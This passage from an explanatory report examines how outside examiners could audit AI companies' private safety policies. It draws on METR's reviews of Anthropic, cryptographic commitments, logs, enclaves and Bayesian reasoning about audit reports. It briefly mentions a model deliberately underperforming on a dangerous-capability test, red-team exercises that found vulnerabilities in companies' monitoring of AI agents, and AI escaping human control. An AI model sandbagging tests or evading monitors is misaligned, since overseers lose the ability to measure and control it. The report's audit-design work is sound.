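| May, four companies | Tests of internal models and confidential evidence | Decide which confidential evidence to release | Nothing else important removed, except where noted |
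| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests | Edit it | METR approved the final text |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| November, speed of research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Redact anything non-public | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

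Anthropic had more control over the text in October than in November, but it made redactions only in November. The most likely reason is that METR had seen much more by then, so there was more to protect. A long list of redactions may therefore indicate that the reviewer had extensive access, so Brandt shouldn't automatically prefer the report with the fewest redactions.

The October review shows that Anthropic once allowed criticism it could have stopped. The veto is still a concern because a vetoed review might leave no public trace, so outsiders can't tell how often a company with that right would use it.

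### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment came closer than any of these other reviews to an audit on the company's premises. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw the company's scores for internal models and its forecasts for a future one.

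METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The terms gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. These disclosure rights came from the approach to transparency that METR had set out in October. In the redaction summary that opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic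 had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

The public can check only part of the case for an acceleration. The main published measure is an index that combines many tests of a model's abilities. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low,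 or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. A sceptic could argue from the published numbers alone that the acceleration was fairly small.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying, perhaps correctly, that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another expert with the same access could have reached a different view, so readers are relying on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

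This problem would be smaller in much of Larkfield's attestation. If the examiner reports that both sign-offs came before the finding left the team in 58 of 60 cases, Brandt has to trust that the examiner read the dates correctly. She loses little by not seeing the files, because two competent people would read the dates the same way. She would lose more if the examiner had to interpret the hidden evidence, for example to decide whether a finding was dangerous.

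It is also unclear how severely the November assessment tested Anthropic's tolerance for bad news. The company was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But the result was awkward for Amodei, who had called on the industry in September to slow down.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena the company. Congress could then check METR's judgement, provided that somebody there read the document closely. PwC's finding about Facebook's partners stayed redacted at the FTC for years.

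### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

While working at Anthropic, METR also read the private version of the company's August risk report, so it could compare the public and private accounts of the speed of research.

In public, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press reports such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

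The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it wrongly presented a close and uncertain judgment as a plain no. That judgment mattered for the company's own commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

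Larkfield could do something similar with its infohazard policy. Suppose it counted five findings that had gone out with only one sign-off and thought a sixth was plausible. It could announce that there had been "fewer than six". An examiner who checked the announcement against the register would find nothing untrue. The examiner would catch the problem only if the criteria required a summary to give the number, the threshold and the company's own doubts.

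This comparison is probably the best evidence so far that it helps to have an outsider read a company's private and public documents side by side. No reader of the public report could have found the discrepancy, and Anthropic didn't use its redaction rights to stop METR from reporting it. But METR didn't publish the correction until 5 November, about twelve weeks after the press had reported the original claim.

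### Evaluators who stay

In a September essay quoted by Gyges, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which would bring them much closer to Larkfield's policies. The team would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compared its members to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By mid-October Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

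Jurkovic and colleagues started the October misalignment review under older terms, without the access that Anthropic describes in its announcement on independent evaluators. They expected different terms to govern later work. The promised right to publish unfavourable findings would be a clear improvement on a veto, even if Anthropic can still redact some details.

A compliance review verifies that a company keeps its commitments. METR had not published one by 5 November, judging by the list of its work in its *Updates*. The closest entries are two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. One took place at Anthropic and the other, with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, at OpenAI. Both teams found new vulnerabilities. These exercises resemble the penetration test that DigiNotar needed, but they don't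 show whether staff followed a written policy throughout a year.

Gyges doubts that METR has enough people for the new role, and argues that if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors, the whole organisation would probably have to withdraw. The concern about staffing has some force, since it took two and a half people eleven weeks to answer a narrow set of questions at one company. Money may not be the main obstacle, as METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

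An embedded evaluator also gives thieves another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It still treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Larkfield could reduce this risk by having the examiner read the infohazard annex at Larkfield's premises without taking a copy.

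### From models to policies

Larkfield's examiner could use METR's redaction statement almost unchanged. The examiner would tell Brandt what Larkfield had the right to remove, whether it had used that right, and whether the opinion depended on anything missing. If Larkfield cut the description of a serious exception, Brandt would at least know that the account was incomplete. The examiner could also publish its review of the original document beside its review of the corrected one, as METR does.

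METR's conclusions are much less useful here than its methods. METR could correctly find that Larkfield's latest model posed little risk of sabotage in the same month that the company's biologists stopped asking for a second sign-off. Brandt cannot learn from the model's behaviour who has read a dangerous finding, or whether the compliance officer answered a worried employee.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, objects to the current enthusiasm for auditing AI companies. Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Talk of "verifying" safety is therefore premature, though policies may be easier to examine than models.

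Her objection is convincing for claims about what a model might do, but much weaker for a promise to answer within ten working days, which an examiner can check against the dates in the case files. It applies again when the examiner has to judge whether following Larkfield's infohazard policy exactly would keep a dangerous finding from spreading. Biologists have no agreed test for that, so an examiner who offers an opinion should publish as much of the reasoning as Larkfield can safely release.

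## Can cryptography reduce the trust placed in the auditor?

METR found the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts by reading both, and everyone else had to trust METR's description of the private one. Brandt would likewise have to trust that Larkfield's examiner read the policy actually in force, saw the original records and ran the tests that the report describes. Cryptography can supply some evidence on all three points without revealing the policy or the records. It works best for questions that can be answered by comparing files or dates.

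### A fingerprint of the secret policy

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A company can therefore publish a fingerprint to commit to a text while keeping the text secret. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, gives a common formula for this, c = Hash(m ‖ r), where c is the fingerprint, m is the text, r is a random value, and ‖ means joining the two.

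Larkfield could commit to its infohazard policy as follows:

1. In late December, Larkfield saves the whole policy, including the private annex, as one file. A computer generates a long random value, which Larkfield also keeps secret.
2. The computer calculates the fingerprint of the file and the random value together. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the result is 64 characters long.
3. Larkfield publishes the fingerprint, and an independent timestamping service signs it with the date.
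4. A year later, Larkfield gives the examiner the file and the random value. The examiner recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches the published one.
5. The examiner compares the file with Larkfield's public summary, tests what staff did, and names the fingerprint and the period in the report.

A commitment should have two properties, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls binding and hiding. Binding means Larkfield can't later pass off a different text as the one it committed to. If a dangerous finding leaked in June and Larkfield showed a court a stricter policy than the examiner had read, the court could recalculate the fingerprint and see that the text was different.

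Hiding means that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the text, which requires the random value. Without it, a former employee who had kept last year's policy could change "two reviewers" to "one reviewer", calculate the fingerprint, and see whether it matched. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) identifies a policy by hashing its text with a version number. This can tell versions apart, but anyone can guess a version number, so Larkfield would need the random value as well.

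The timestamp proves only that the file existed by that date, not that anyone had sent it to the biologists. Larkfield could also timestamp a strict policy and a lax one on the same day and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, it would have to keep one public list showing a single current fingerprint for each policy.

Brandt still couldn't read the criteria, so an accountant couldn't report to her on compliance with the secret text. She also couldn't tell whether the policy was adequate, because the fingerprint of the one-line policy that only required researchers to log a date would be as long as that of a forty-page one. But a regulator or a second examiner could later repeat the work and use the fingerprint to confirm that they had the same text, which gives the first examiner a reason to be careful.

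Larkfield could go a little further by hashing each section separately and combining the hashes in a branching structure called a Merkle tree. It could then publish the two-reviewer rule word for word and prove to Brandt that the rule belonged to the committed policy, but a section she hadn't seen could still let the chief executive waive it.

### Logs that expose later changes

In an append-only log, each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint that follows. Anyone can read the entries in the public logs of website certificates that came into use after the DigiNotar break-in. Larkfield would keep its entries private and publish only the latest fingerprint every evening.

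Suppose a finding left the team on 5 March with one sign-off. In November, shortly before the examiner arrives, a manager inserts a second sign-off dated 4 March. The examiner recalculates the fingerprints from the log and finds that they don't match the published ones from March onward. The manager could add the sign-off at the end of the log instead, but its position would show that it was entered in November. Deleting an entry would also cause a mismatch.

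This works only if people outside Larkfield keep copies of the published fingerprints. Otherwise the company could rebuild the whole log and replace all the published fingerprints.

A log could also protect employees who report a breach. The system would give each of them a receipt showing where their report sits in the log. If the compliance officer later deleted the report, the employee could show the receipt to the examiner. Larkfield should publish a fingerprint every evening, even when there are no new reports, because publishing only after a report would reveal when the employee made it.

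Larkfield could commit to its complete register before the examiner chose a sample of files, so that staff couldn't tidy up only the files they expected the examiner to open. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a scheme that uses the same order to check AI computations spread over many machines. Each machine commits to its results before anyone knows which ones the checkers will inspect.

VeriLLM derives the sample from all the machines' commitments together, which would be risky with only one company. Suppose five of Larkfield's sixty findings lack a second sign-off and the examiner checks fifteen at random. The sample would miss all five about 22% of the time. If Larkfield's fingerprint determined the sample, the company could change a trivial detail and recalculate until the sample missed all five, which would take four or five attempts on average. Using a public lottery held after the commitment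 to choose the sample would prevent this, and would also stop a lenient examiner from picking easy files.

The log can't reveal events that nobody enters. Every fingerprint will still match if a researcher emails a dangerous finding to forty colleagues without registering it, or if an employee never writes a complaint because a manager said over lunch that complaints end careers. The log also can't detect a false entry made on the right day, so invented board minutes like those Delve allegedly supplied would have passed if they had been logged on time.

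Automatic recording would close part of this gap. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. An examiner could compare these records with a register of findings. But the published goal doesn't include a way for outsiders to detect later changes to the records, and even complete computer records would leave out unrecorded conversations held in person.

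### Tests inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs inside. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which is what computer engineers mean by "attestation".

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to run an auditor's test on a company's model without showing the auditor the model or the company the questions. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The company and the auditor check the chip's signed statement, then send in the model and the test, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and releases a single score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. This second statement goes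 into a public log. When customers later use the model through an enclave, they can check that their answers come from the model that received the score.

The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small public model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Amazon's enclaves had no access to GPUs, the fast chips that normally run AI models, so the prototype processed about 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the prices in the paper, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Moving from GPUs to ordinary processors multiplied the cost by 21.7, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

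Memory limits also required compressing the model, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 51%. The largest models are far bigger, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that co-hosted a meeting on these methods in May, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that current enclaves are generally impractical for models whose weights fill several terabytes.

An enclave replaces some trust in the auditor with trust in the chip's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model. Physical tampering is another danger. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia's claimed protection for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Larkfield, the company being audited, would have the best opportunity to attack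 an enclave in its own building, so somebody else should host the machine.

For an infohazard policy, the register would be the data to protect. The examiner could write a short program that checks whether both sign-offs came before each finding left the team. Larkfield would load the register into the enclave, and the program would release only the result, such as "58 of 60". Brandt could then rely less on the examiner to count honestly, and no outsider would have to read a dangerous finding. But a biologist who never saw the findings couldn't judge whether the reviewers had classified them correctly. Larkfield could also load an incomplete register, unless the program checked it against the published log.

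The company can undermine a model test too if it sees the questions early. In the workflow illustrated in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the company receives the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could tune the model to the audit. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, and the enclave would still sign the low score.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

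A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a computation gave a certain result without seeing its secret inputs. Checking the proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker, but producing it takes far more computing than the original task.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with outside researchers. The provider commits to a model's weights and can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that independent evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

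FlashProve is much faster, but still requires a lot of computation. The table compares it with the enclave prototype, using FlashProve figures from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
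| Hardware | Ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud | One Nvidia H100, with 24 processor cores |
| Speed | 1.8 tokens a second | About 110 tokens a second, for 24 requests at once |
| Overhead | About 48 times the price per token on a GPU | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of normal use |
| Setup | Up to two minutes to load the model | 39 minutes per model, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Checking | Verify the chip's signature | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

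FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too short for many safety tests. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while real services use floating-point numbers. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the two can diverge on long texts, which might leave an honest provider unable to produce a proof. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random choice among possible next words, and that a reply cut short passes as a complete shorter one. A provider could therefore remove a warning from the end of an answer without invalidating the proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formally verified protocol and running code all match.

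Checking only random parts of the computation takes fewer resources. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the time from minutes to milliseconds this way, but with a weaker guarantee. Song's system also checks samples, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. A reader who learned only that a proof was valid would not know which limit the provider had chosen.

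Anthropic has settled for a broader approach internally. It reported in October that a prototype was checking whether outputs from its live service came from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one harmless glitch. Signatures help a company detect an intruder who tampers with its model. They are less useful to outsiders because the company holds the signing keys. Song dismisses a signed receipt as a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

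A zero-knowledge proof covers only "a precisely specified computation" (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). Comparing dates in Larkfield's register is precise enough, and should take far less computing than running a large model. No one can yet precisely specify a computation that determines whether a result would help someone build a weapon.

### What Larkfield could use now

Larkfield could commit to all three policies this month with free software. The log would take more work, because staff would have to record decisions in it as they made them, but the technique is old and doesn't need special chips. These tools would strengthen the examiner's evidence about which text was in force and whether anyone had changed the records later. They would be most useful for the security team's quarterly checks and the compliance officer's deadlines, because compliance there depends mostly on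 dates.

The enclave is a reasonable next step for the infohazard register, because comparing sixty pairs of dates would avoid the memory and speed problems of running a model. Someone would have to build it first, and an independent programmer would have to confirm that the program tested what the report claimed. Zero-knowledge proofs of a large model's answers are still too slow and limited for routine use in audits, and they wouldn't help with any of Larkfield's three policies.

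Larkfield's examiner would also still have to interview staff privately. If the log showed no breach reports all year, the examiner could confirm that nobody had deleted one, but would have to ask employees whether they had been afraid to write one.

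## How far should a favourable report change an outsider's mind?

How much a clean report on Larkfield should raise Brandt's confidence depends mainly on how often the examiner would write the same report about a company whose controls had failed. A wide scope, an independent examiner and tamper-evident logs all make that mistake rarer, so they make a clean report stronger evidence. Brandt can calculate the increase with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

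### One clean report, two examiners

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. In this form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are Brandt's odds before she reads the report, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean report if Larkfield's controls work, divided by the chance of one if they don't.

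Suppose Brandt starts with a 60% belief that Larkfield's security controls work, or odds of 1.5. A strict examiner would give a clean report 95% of the time if the controls work and 15% of the time if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.3, so a clean report raises her odds to 9.5, or a probability of about 90%. A lenient examiner would pass failing controls 60% of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.6 and she ends at about 70%.

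These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates for AI companies. The table also includes a more sceptical reader, who starts at 20%, and shows what Brandt should think after an unfavourable report.

| | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean report if controls work | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of a clean report if they don't | 15% | 60% |
| Brandt's belief after a clean report | 90% | 70% |
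| The sceptic's belief after a clean report | 61% | 28% |
| Brandt's belief after an unfavourable report | 8% | 16% |

A strict examiner and a lenient one would both pass a good company, so Larkfield can't show that its examiner is strict by pointing to the good companies that passed. Brandt would learn more from how often the examiner had failed companies that deserved to fail. The likelihood ratio can even fall below one, in which case a favourable sign should lower confidence, as with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

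### How many files did the examiner open?

Part of the difference between a strict and a lenient examiner is the size of the sample. If a company mishandles a fraction f of its cases, one randomly chosen case looks fine with probability 1 − f, and n of them all look fine with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one mishandled case is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose Larkfield's staff open the model weights thousands of times a year, and in 2% of those sessions somebody not on the access list borrows a colleague's account. The examiner picks sessions at random and compares each with door records to see who was there. A check of 25 sessions has about a 40% chance of finding at least one borrowed account. It takes 149 sessions to raise the chance to 95%.

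This is one way to arrive at the rates in the table. An examiner who checks 25 sessions and passes Larkfield if they all look fine will miss the problem 60% of the time, as the lenient examiner does. Checking 94 sessions cuts that to 15%.

Real samples are often closer to the smaller number. FRC's *Audit sampling* (2023), a review by Britain's audit regulator, compared the methods of seven large firms. For a control that operates many times a day, the firms tested from 10 to 60 items, though they rarely used either extreme. For a quarterly control, they tested one to three of the year's four quarters. If Larkfield's security team skipped one of its four rechecks of the access list and the examiner tested two quarters at random, the examiner would miss the lapse half the time.

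Some examiners also allow a few exceptions. Linford & Co, an American firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, gives the example of checking whether 389 employees attended security training. The examiner starts with 25 people, expands the sample to 40 after one absence and to 60 after a second, and fails the control only after a third. If 2% of the staff had skipped the training, this procedure would pass the control about nine times in ten.

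That is reasonable for a training course, where a few absences do little harm. A clean sample of 25 gives 90% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9%. Auditors choose the failure rate they can tolerate before they choose the sample. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, gives 5% or less as a reasonable limit when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample, and treats 60 items without an exception as acceptable evidence that the 5% limit is met. But a 5% failure rate would be alarming for access to model weights. Brandt needs to know the sample size and the limit, because "no exceptions" could describe a sample of 25 sessions or 149.

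### Complaints that nobody logged

The formula works only if the records the examiner samples from include the mishandled cases. Suppose ten Larkfield employees complained to the compliance officer last year. The officer logged eight of the complaints, answered all eight on time and threw the other two away. Within the log, f is zero, so the examiner has no chance of finding a failure, whether they read five entries or all eight.

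The PCAOB standard makes the same point about financial audits. Checking the debts a company has recorded won't reveal debts it left out, so an auditor looking for those should start from a source that would include them. To look for unrecorded sales, for instance, the auditor can sample shipping documents. At Larkfield, the examiner could start from exit interviews, or privately ask a random sample of staff whether they had ever raised a concern, and then check whether each concern appears in the log.

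If the examiner reads only the log, a company that discards complaints is as likely to get a clean report as one that handles them all properly. The likelihood ratio for that failure is one, so reading the report should leave Brandt's estimate at 60%.

### Trying several auditors

Suppose Larkfield hires several strict examiners, keeps the bad reports to itself and publishes a clean one. Each examiner has a 15% chance of passing controls that don't work. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of k examiners passes such controls is 1 − 0.85^k. Larkfield would almost certainly get a clean report if its controls worked, so the likelihood ratio falls towards one as k grows.

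| Examiners tried | Chance of at least one clean report if controls don't work | Brandt's belief, if she knows how many Larkfield tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 90% |
| 2 | 28% | 84% |
| 3 | 39% | 80% |
| 5 | 56% | 73% |
| 10 | 80% | 65% |

When Larkfield gets five tries, a clean report from a strict examiner is only slightly stronger evidence than one from the lenient examiner. If Brandt believes that Larkfield hired only one examiner, she will be 90% confident when she should be 73% confident, even though every examiner worked honestly.

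Skreta and Veldkamp reach a similar result for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the published ratings are still too favourable because the company selling the asset discloses only the highest one. Choosing among ratings helps the company only if the agencies disagree, and they disagree more about complex assets. More competition among agencies makes the bias worse. Letting investors commission the ratings removes the bias, but demand could then be too low for anyone to produce them.

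*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* provides some evidence from bond markets. Rating agencies that tend to favour a company are more likely to rate its new bonds, especially when a bond has only one rating. Companies also often delay less favourable ratings until they have sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings default more often, although investors account for the bias.

At Larkfield, shopping for a favourable examiner would achieve little on questions of dates, but it would work much better on whether reviewers were right to call a finding harmless. It also matters whether the examiners' errors are independent. If every examiner relies on the same incomplete register, they will all make the same mistake, so Larkfield gains less from a second opinion, as would Brandt.

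Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses how a buyer should respond to a seller who has many pieces of evidence but can show only a few. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Brandt could reason this way if she knew that Larkfield had hired five examiners, but usually only Larkfield knows the number.

### Should silence count against a company?

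If Larkfield publishes no report, economic theory suggests Brandt should assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using the example of a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Likewise, they conclude that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. Since the seller gains nothing by being vague, they might as well state the true number.

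By the same reasoning, if a company says at least 90% of its dangerous findings had both sign-offs, Brandt should read this as exactly 90%. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and in his model it also leads the seller to disclose everything that matters to the buyer.

Grossman assumes that anyone can check the seller's statement afterwards at no cost. Buyers can count apples, but they can't check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, and they can't check Larkfield's sign-offs without an examiner. The argument therefore counts against a company that could have obtained a credible report and chose not to publish one.

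A company's silence is weaker evidence of poor safety controls if publishing is expensive. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace this point to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia, who showed that sellers of middling quality stay silent when disclosure costs more than it earns them. A small AI developer might have sound controls but no money for an audit. A company might also stay silent because the details would help someone build a weapon, though that is a better reason to withhold the details than to withhold the conclusion.

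Outsiders can also infer less from silence if they don't know whether the company has anything to disclose, as Dye showed in 1985. Companies with bad results can then pass for companies that never hired an examiner. Suppose every company like Larkfield hires the strict examiner and publishes only clean reports. Silence would mean a bad report, and Brandt's belief should fall from 60% to 8%. If only half hire one, and good and bad companies are equally likely to do so, it should fall to 46%. If one in ten does, it should fall only to 58%.

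The White House accord changes this for its six signatories. Once a signatory has publicly hired an auditor, it can no longer use the excuse that nobody has examined it. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a signatory's silence in January 2027 will mean little, but by 2028 it should count for much more.

Readers may not infer bad news from silence even when they should. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, correctly expecting this to work. Many of the others weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Brandt will see few reports on AI companies and will seldom find out whether she read them correctly, so she has little chance to learn from experience.

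### Why a certifier may reveal little

A certifier may also prefer to tell the public very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

For example, suppose companies sell products whose values to customers are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own product's value, and customers assume that an uncertified product is worth 0. A certifier that approves everyone can charge each company almost 50, because customers will pay the average value for a certified product. Every company buys the certificate to avoid looking worthless, and customers learn nothing from it. If the certifier published exact values, a company whose product is worth 10 would not pay almost 50 to have that announced.

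Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Competition does harm in the result on ratings shopping, but the models differ in what the seller controls. Competition is more likely to help Brandt if companies can't hide the reports they dislike.

The company's own choice of test can have a similar effect. In DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), sellers pick a test in private and can hide a bad result by claiming to have no result. They tend to choose simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass. A regulator can make prices reflect quality better by raising the pass mark. If Larkfield proposes its own criteria, it has the same temptation to make them easy to meet.

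Asseyer and Weksler show, however, that a less precise certificate can give the market more information overall if it is cheap enough for nearly every seller to get one. They point to Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, which covers 96% of the dishwasher market. Credit ratings are much finer-grained, but only about half of American municipal bonds have one. These examples fit the theory but don't prove it, since bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways. A one-sentence opinion on Larkfield could still be useful if the pass mark were public and demanding and almost every large AI company had to be assessed against it.

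### Rare disasters

Sampling works poorly for rare, catastrophic failures. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from FSIS, the agency that inspects American meat, lists 300 samples for a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of cases, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. Larkfield has about sixty dangerous findings a year. If one in a thousand leaked, an examiner would need about fifty years of findings to have the same chance of seeing a leak.

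Checking all sixty doesn't solve this. Larkfield has a 94% chance of a year without leaks if the rate is one in a thousand, and a chance above 99.9% if it is one in 100,000. The likelihood ratio between the two is only about 1.06, so a year without leaks barely helps distinguish a fairly safe company from a far safer one.

An examiner learns more by testing the steps meant to prevent a leak, because those fail more often than leaks occur. But the protection the steps give together also depends on whether their failures are related. If each of Larkfield's two reviewers wrongly clears one dangerous finding in twenty and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly clear one in 400, or about one every seven years. If the second reviewer copies the first, the rate stays at one in twenty, or three a year. The files contain two signatures either way, but the examiner could tell the difference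 by counting how often the second reviewer disagreed with the first.

The clean report raises Brandt's confidence that the controls work from 60% to 90%, which still leaves a 10% chance that they don't. Suppose the yearly risk of a leak that leads to catastrophe is 1% if the controls don't work and zero if they do. Her estimate of that risk then falls from 0.4% to about 0.1%. But the report covers only compliance, so she can't use it to judge whether the policy itself is strong enough. If the policy is so weak that even a company that follows it faces a 0.5% risk, her estimate should fall only from 0.7% to 0.55%.

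A critic could fairly object that nobody can estimate these probabilities, because no AI company has had enough catastrophes or audits to supply a rate. A figure such as 0.1% looks like a measurement but is one guess multiplied by another. Auditors also use guesses of this kind for planning. In an appendix to the PCAOB standard, an auditor who judges that a company's controls would miss half of the serious errors, and that other checks would miss 30% of the errors that remained, can accept a 33% risk of error in the sample and still keep the overall risk at 5%. The standard warns that the formula leaves out some factors. The FRC found that some audit teams had overestimated the assurance from their other checks and so tested too few items.

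The objection is right about catastrophe, and Brandt shouldn't tell her agency that the yearly risk is 0.1%. It is weaker against the calculation for ordinary controls, where she can start from the confidence she wants and work out how reliable the examiner must be. To raise her confidence that the controls work from 60% to 90%, she needs a likelihood ratio of at least six, so the examiner must pass failing controls no more than about 16% of the time. She can't measure that rate, but she can ask whether it is believable given a sample of 25 and an examiner chosen by Larkfield.

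For the worst outcomes, the examiner can check every item instead of a sample. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of missing an error. At Larkfield, the examiner would check every finding the reviewers placed in the most dangerous class, plus any unregistered findings in the researchers' notebooks.

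## What would a credible report on private AI policies contain?

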